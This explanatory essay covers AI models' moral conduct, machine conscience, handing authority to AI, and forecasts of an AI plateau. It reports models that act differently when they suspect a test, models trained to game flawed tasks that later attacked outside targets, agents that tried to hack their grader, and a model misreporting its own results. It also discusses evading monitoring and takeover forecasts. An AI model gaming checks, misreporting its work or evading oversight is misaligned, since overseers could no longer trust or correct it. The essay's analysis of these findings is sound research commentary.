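A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respected warnings. All six did so less often in the test than in comparable real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models often guessed the purpose of the test wrongly. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 23% when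 they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. The tests matched real cases only approximately, but the result means that the fall from 39% to 3% in the sandbox test could overstate or understate the real improvement.

### Does scale bring better conduct?

If larger models behave better, continued scaling might narrow the moral gap without much extra effort. Kaplan has offered some evidence for this. Anthropic put four models of different sizes through the later stages of training together. An automated audit then scored their misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intended. 机器之心 reports the scores:

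| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan suggests that a model with stronger pretraining generalises better from examples of good conduct. He worries more about reinforcement learning, because heavy training on flawed tasks can strengthen a habit of cheating.

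He also calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 had the best result, but it also had the highest score for suspecting tests, which makes its result the hardest to trust. The models' results span only about half a point, and it is unclear how much that difference affects what a model does in practice.

Comparisons between generations don't show a steady benefit from size. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that it did better on the audit than Mythos 5, a model from a larger class. Mythos 5.1, also from the larger class, did slightly worse than Opus 5, according to its own system card. In the simulated security incident, the mid-sized Sonnet 5 did severe harm in 12% of runs, the lowest rate of the eight models.

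The choice of training tasks seems to matter at least as much. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks designed to teach it about limits. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model scored only if it accepted failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable, a decision the company now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more of these tasks. The copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, where lower is better. The released model scored 4.1.

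Theory also gives reason to doubt that intelligence alone leads to good conduct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to achieve an end, and this skill doesn't determine which end to pursue. If a programmer reverses the scores that a chess program gives to positions, the same search will look for ways to lose.

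*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a coding error at OpenAI that reversed a language model's reward, so training favoured whatever human graders liked least. The graders had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write it fluently.

Some philosophers, following Kant, reply that a fully rational agent would recognise its moral duties and that this recognition would motivate it. EVR is an awkward case for them, because he could reason normally about moral problems but managed his own life badly. They could answer that his reasoning was less complete than the tests suggested.

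A better reply is that Bostrom's claim is about what is possible, not what is likely. Language models learn from text by people who care about right and wrong, and developers reward them for behaving well, so decent goals may be common among them. But that would be a result of how people trained them, and a different developer could train an equally intelligent model to pursue something else.

### Training a character

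Developers increasingly try to give models a stable character instead of correcting faults one at a time. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential method in which a model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the improved answer straight away. Next, the model compares answers in pairs and picks the one that better fits the principles, and these choices supply the scores for reinforcement learning. People write the principles, but they don't have to label every answer.

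Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies less on separate rules. In it, Anthropic explains the reasons for the conduct it recommends, hoping that Claude will apply them to cases nobody foresaw. In a line that cheema quotes, Anthropic also asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested or observed. This resembles the accountant's reason for reporting a mistake nobody else would find.

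The constitution also tells Claude to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical views. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it. Anthropic's reason is that imperfect training might give a model bad values without anyone noticing. Acting on its conscience would then do harm, and people would need to be able to correct it. The drawback is that a model with good values would also have to accept correction when the people were wrong.

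What a model learns in one setting can affect its behaviour in others. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks. In a simplified simulation of another company's security incident, this version attacked an outside organisation in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Aristotle thought people become just by doing just acts, and something similar may apply to models. If so, a few badly designed training tasks could undo some of the good that a well-written constitution does.

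### Could a trained disposition be a conscience?

On a functional view of the mind, a mental state is defined by what it does, whether in a brain or a computer. On this view, a system would have a conscience if it monitored its own conduct, recognised when it fell short of its standards and corrected itself for that reason, even when doing so put it at a disadvantage and nobody was watching. It wouldn't matter that developers had trained it to do so. Parents also train children with praise and punishment, and many children come to hold themselves to the same standards after their parents stop checking.

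A functionalist can say that conscience comes in degrees, so an occasional lapse would not rule it out either. Melissa Bateson and colleagues (2006) put up a poster beside an honesty box for drinks in a university coffee room, and people paid nearly three times as much in weeks when it showed a pair of eyes as when it showed flowers. Later studies of this effect have had mixed results, but few people would claim to behave exactly the same in private as in public.

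By that standard, current models have some of the parts. They can criticise their own answers, and they refuse some requests even when this displeases the user. They are less reliable at acting on their standards, as shown by the training episodes in which Mythos 5 reasoned that the tests wouldn't check. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 sometimes misreported the numbers its own solutions used, a discrepancy that a working conscience would have prompted it to admit.

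On an experience-based view, a conscience has to be felt. A program could raise an internal alarm whenever it broke a rule, but a person who feels the pain Mill describes also minds having done wrong. If a system has no experiences, nothing matters to it, and it has no conscience however well it behaves. The case of EVR gives this view some support. Damasio thought EVR made bad choices because he had lost the emotional signals that normally steer decisions. If feelings connect judgement to action in people, a machine without them might lack something important in practice too.

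A functionalist can answer that the case only shows how human brains work, and that a machine could connect judgement to action in another way. Someone who holds the experience-based view could accept this and still deny that the machine had a conscience. Behavioural tests cannot settle that disagreement. The machine's statements about itself are weak evidence, because language models learn to talk about guilt from text written by people who have felt it, and developers shape how models describe themselves.

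A hospital that wants a dependable AI system can mostly ignore whether the system cares about right and wrong and look at how it behaves. The question matters much more for deciding whether a machine can deserve blame, whether its apology means anything, or whether people could wrong it. Researchers have no accepted method for detecting experience in a machine, so nobody yet knows whether AI systems are close to caring about right and wrong or have not begun to.

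### Who should answer for a decision?

Even a machine with excellent judgement might have no right to decide. AI leaders argued about this publicly in November 2026, after an Axios article, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), described discussions inside Anthropic. According to people familiar with those discussions, some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also cited a February New York Times interview in which Dario Amodei said people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

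Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against such ideas, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not accept handing society over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

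Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its story. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length, he compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but argues that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguishes an AI system that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), he also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building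 much the same products, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

Amodei's distinction works well for driving and for running a country, but many decisions have features of both. A system could decide from beginning to end whether to release a prisoner on parole, but that decision is also a use of the state's power over a person. For such cases it helps to ask who would be answerable, meaning who would have to give reasons to the people affected, hear their objections and face consequences for carelessness or unfairness.

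A machine can give reasons, and a court could overturn its decisions. But it is hard to see what punishing a machine would achieve, and if it has no experiences, it can't feel blamed. Its makers may not deserve blame either if they could not have predicted what it would do. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Requiring a person to make every decision would ensure that someone was responsible for it, but would sometimes lead to many more mistakes. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 5% of 10,000 patients and an AI system would misdiagnose 2%. Relying on the doctors would mean 300 more wrong diagnoses. Instead, the system could make the diagnoses, while the hospital's managers took responsibility for choosing it, checking its results and compensating the patients it harmed. Airlines already take responsibility for autopilots in a similar way.

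A human signature on each decision can be a poor substitute for moral judgement. If a doctor has to approve 1,000 diagnoses in an eight-hour day, the doctor has about 29 seconds for each. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

Holding an institution accountable works best when people agree on what a good result is. Nearly everyone wants a correct diagnosis, but people disagree about what sentencing a criminal or dividing a budget between schools and pensions should achieve, so a machine's record of success can't settle who should make those decisions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* separates whether a system's moral views are justified from whether imposing them would be politically legitimate. Voters can remove a government whose values they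 reject, which gives them a reason to keep such decisions with people even if a machine would decide more wisely.

AI systems could still help people make moral decisions. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the view that AI advisers should encourage people to examine their assumptions and reason for themselves rather than act as moral authorities.

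Formal authority may not be worth much if people stop understanding what they are deciding. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. A minister will find it very hard to overrule a system whose reasoning they can't follow and whose advice always served their predecessors well. thezvi, in *AI #197*, opposes a handover but warns that "‘Handover is not the plan’ is not a plan", because there would be strong pressure to rely on a superintelligent system and every known alternative also has serious problems. A law that reserved certain decisions for people would protect little unless governments also kept enough expertise to reach a different decision from the machine's.

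## How likely is a plateau, and how would one be recognised?

Governments will have less time to build that expertise if AI keeps improving at its present pace. Forecasters disagree about whether it will, partly because they are predicting different things.

### What forecasters expect

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training from human feedback that made chatbots usable, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In the transcript, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), a takeover means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than one person could stop the American military. He thinks the chance would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could, but hopes it is much lower because they won't. He has no quantitative model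 behind that estimate. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

We can't infer the chance of a plateau from these figures, because AI could become extremely capable and stay under control. Christiano's views on the pace of progress are more relevant. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he accepts progress must slow eventually, but sees no evidence that it will in the next four years and finds another ten years of progress "reasonably likely". In two months he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, though he has little confidence in the data. As one reason, he said that AI's success rate on a test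 of freelance jobs that take about ten hours had risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year. The test appears to be the Remote Labor Index, where the best score in July was 16.1%.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and then rapidly accelerates AI research. In December 2025 the group pushed its forecast for fully automated coding about three years later, mainly because it expected less help from AI before that point. Events in 2026 favoured the earlier dates. METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic, which thezvi considers several months ahead of the original scenario.

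Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote in spring 2026 that the group's default model put a rapid takeoff about two years away. He expected something like AGI in three to four years if trends merely continued. He also named results that would show whether progress was speeding up, and we can now check some of them. From Anthropic's capability index, he estimated that Claude Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success and six hours at 80%. METR measured about 16 hours at 50%, which is the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure, and four hours at 80%. Todd also wondered whether Anthropic's revenue growth would fall back towards OpenAI's slower rate. It did not, and Anthropic's revenue rose ninefold during 2026.

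In December 2024 Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra has already converted one major proof. If Marcus loses he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses he gives $20,000. Those odds favoured Marcus on average unless Brundage had more than a 91% chance of winning, so the bet is weak evidence of how confident Marcus was.

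Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, calls large language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds models of how the physical world behaves. Those models are also neural networks, so LeCun is predicting a limit for language models, not for deep learning as a whole.

### How the question changes the answer

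In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Some may have meant only that pretraining larger models wouldn't be enough, and the industry has since relied heavily on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A respondent who expected rapid progress from new methods could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected a plateau.

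An earlier survey shows how much wording can matter. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast, and that a single date from such a survey deserves little weight.

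In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to estimate the likelihood of different AI scenarios for 2030. On average, the experts gave a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much, and 23% to rapid progress, in which it outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures. They answered before AI had solved any of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and the slow scenario is less likely now that it has. AI could also keep improving for years in the slow scenario, so the 28% is not an estimate of the chance of a plateau.

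Several of these forecasts could all be right. Scaling up the methods of early 2025 might not have been enough to reach general intelligence, as most of the researchers in the 2025 survey thought, and newer methods might still keep progress going for another decade, as Christiano expects. Marcus and Christiano disagree more directly, because Marcus doubts that today's gains will make AI reliable enough to work unsupervised.

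### S-curves, computer chips and AI winters

Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off. On a graph this makes an S-curve. Critics reasonably expect AI to follow one, since nothing physical grows exponentially forever. But the early part of the curve doesn't reveal where the top is. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, nearly doubles each year, and has a ceiling of *L*. Its value after *t* years is

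*L* / (1 + (*L* − 1) × 2^(−*t*)).

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 |

After two years the curves differ by less than 3%, so a small measurement error would hide the difference. By the time growth has visibly slowed, the quantity with the lower ceiling is already much of the way to that ceiling.

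AI progress is also hard to forecast because capability has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Stretching the top of the scale could make a steady rise look like an acceleration. Epoch AI found that growth on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. The essay warns that the way researchers choose and build tests may have caused both changes.

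People who expect continued progress often cite Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades because engineers replaced each technique when it stopped delivering gains. When clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, because faster chips would have overheated, manufacturers put several processors on one chip. Later they built transistors upwards as well as shrinking them. Similarly, reinforcement learning raised AI capabilities during the stall in OpenAI's pretraining.

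However, people remember Moore's law because the replacements arrived. The speed of passenger aircraft, by contrast, levelled off, and today's airliners cruise about as fast as the Boeing 707 did when it entered service in 1958. Engineers knew how to go faster, and Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound, but it was noisy and burned too much fuel to be more than a luxury. AI could plateau in the same way if better models remained possible but cost more than customers would pay.

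AI research has slumped twice. Funders cut their support in the mid-1970s, after early programs failed on problems outside simple, artificial settings. In the late 1980s, companies lost interest in expert systems, which followed thousands of hand-written rules and were expensive to maintain. In both cases, the technology had few profitable uses when enthusiasm faded. Today's AI industry earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a complete loss of interest is much less likely.

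A financial crash is still possible. Infobae reported that shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, fell 12% on 4 December 2026 after a report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled almost 20% below its quarterly target. The investor Steve Eisman thinks that a slower building programme would help the large technology companies by leaving them with more cash, but that an abrupt stop would be very bad. A crash would slow the growth of computing power without showing that deep learning had reached a technical limit. Internet use kept growing after the crash of 2000, partly because the cables that bankrupt companies had laid were still there.

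### Slowing down on purpose

Developers or governments could also limit progress deliberately. In September 2026, Amodei argued for doing so because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because agents in an OpenAI test had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded them. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks even one or two extra years for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

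In November he asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work. Suppose a company produces a new generation every six months and can't start on the next until the wait is over. A 14-day wait would reduce its pace by about 7%, and a 90-day wait by a third. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the previous model. Rules like these would slow progress but wouldn't cause a plateau.

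Developers could cause a plateau by adopting a proposal in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki suggests that they agree on a limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. If monitoring never reached the agreed standard, the limit would become permanent. He hasn't proposed a number for the limit. At its average pace since April, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 in about two months. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at that level, so developers have very little time to negotiate.

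Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would stop the wrong models, since it would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes two further objections. A developer could easily evade the limit by changing its training in ways that made the loss look worse without weakening the model. Companies would also rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models bad behaviour. Lorica adds Anthropic's point that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

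Limits on training compute have a similar weakness. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that most AI laws assumed larger pretraining runs were the route to more advanced systems. California's law on frontier AI, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating research. A combination would be harder to game, because a company that hid its progress on one measure would probably reveal it on another. But outsiders would have to check the figures. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from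 its 14-day rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, reports that companies have given evaluators some access, but not as much as an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

A private agreement may also be illegal. Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accusing them of agreeing to restrict improvements to their products. Infobae notes that in 1978 the US Supreme Court told businesses that if they think competition is dangerous, they should make that argument to Congress. A law could remove this legal obstacle and bind unwilling companies. But President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and Beijing has dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

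Amodei says that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If every lead seems too small, a limit on AI development will never take effect. A binding limit needs a law, inspectors with real access, penalties that exceed the profit from breaking it, and either Chinese participation or an agreed lead at which America would start to slow. None of these is in place, so a deliberate plateau looks unlikely in the next few years.

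### A practical test

A good test has to ignore pauses like the 14-month one in 2023–24, so two years is a sensible period. At the current rate of about 14 points a year, the best score on Epoch AI's index should rise by about 28 points in that time. A rise of more than 20 would count as continued growth, 5 to 20 as slower growth, and less than 5 as a plateau in capabilities. These boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, and the index would need enough hard tests to measure an improvement. Other measures can show whether the result is genuine:

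| Measure | Continued growth | Slower growth | True plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Keeps falling at several developers | Falls less each year | Stops falling, and other kinds of training don't make up for it |
| Capability index, over two years | Rises more than 20 points | Rises 5 to 20 points | Rises less than 5 points, with hard tests still unsolved |
| Success on real tasks | Rises on unfamiliar work as well as familiar work | Rises mainly on work that developers can train for | Stays well below what professionals achieve |
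| Spending | Revenue and investment both keep growing | Investment levels off, but customers still want more computing | Developers can afford larger training runs but find them no longer worthwhile |
| New ideas | AI supplies a growing share of useful new methods | People still supply most of them | Neither people nor AI find methods that improve the largest models |

No single row is enough to identify a plateau, because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat while its models improved, and spending can fall because interest rates rise. The price of renting chips helps to distinguish a shortage of computing power from a lack of demand. Todd reports that this price usually falls by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. We would expect it to fall if customers had stopped finding uses for better AI.

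The share of new ideas that come from people is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Developers could record who or what first proposed each method that improved a large model, and let evaluators check the records. A falling human share would suggest that AI was taking over research only if the total number of useful ideas held up. If the share fell because people had run out of ideas, progress could be slowing.

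A company that withholds its best systems, for safety or to save computing power, may also seem from its released models to have stalled when it hasn't. Anyone applying the test should therefore ask for scores from internal models too, and find out whether the company slowed down deliberately.

### If growth in computing power halved

The following case is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses the earlier rough figures, in which compute grows 2.5-fold and methods become three times as efficient each year, and assumes that each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points to the capability index. If the growth of compute halves, so that compute doubles half as often, it grows 1.58-fold a year.

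| | Growth in effective compute each year | Rise in the index over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 7.5 times | 28 points |
| Compute growth halves, methods continue | 4.7 times | 22 points |
| Growth in both halves | 2.7 times | 14 points |
| Compute growth halves, methods stop improving | 1.6 times | 6 points |

If methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at 77% of its present pace. After one year the index would be only about three points below the current trend, a gap that could easily be measurement error. Even after two years the result would count as continued growth. Only the last case comes close to a plateau, so a lasting plateau would probably require methods to stop improving as well as computing power to grow more slowly.

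On this test, the chance that a two-year plateau in capabilities begins before 2030 is perhaps 10%. The chance of two years of slower growth is higher, perhaps 40%, because investment can't keep rising at its present rate unless revenue catches up. Both figures are judgements. If OpenAI and Anthropic each trained two generations with substantially more compute and gained almost nothing, the chance of a plateau should rise well above 50%.
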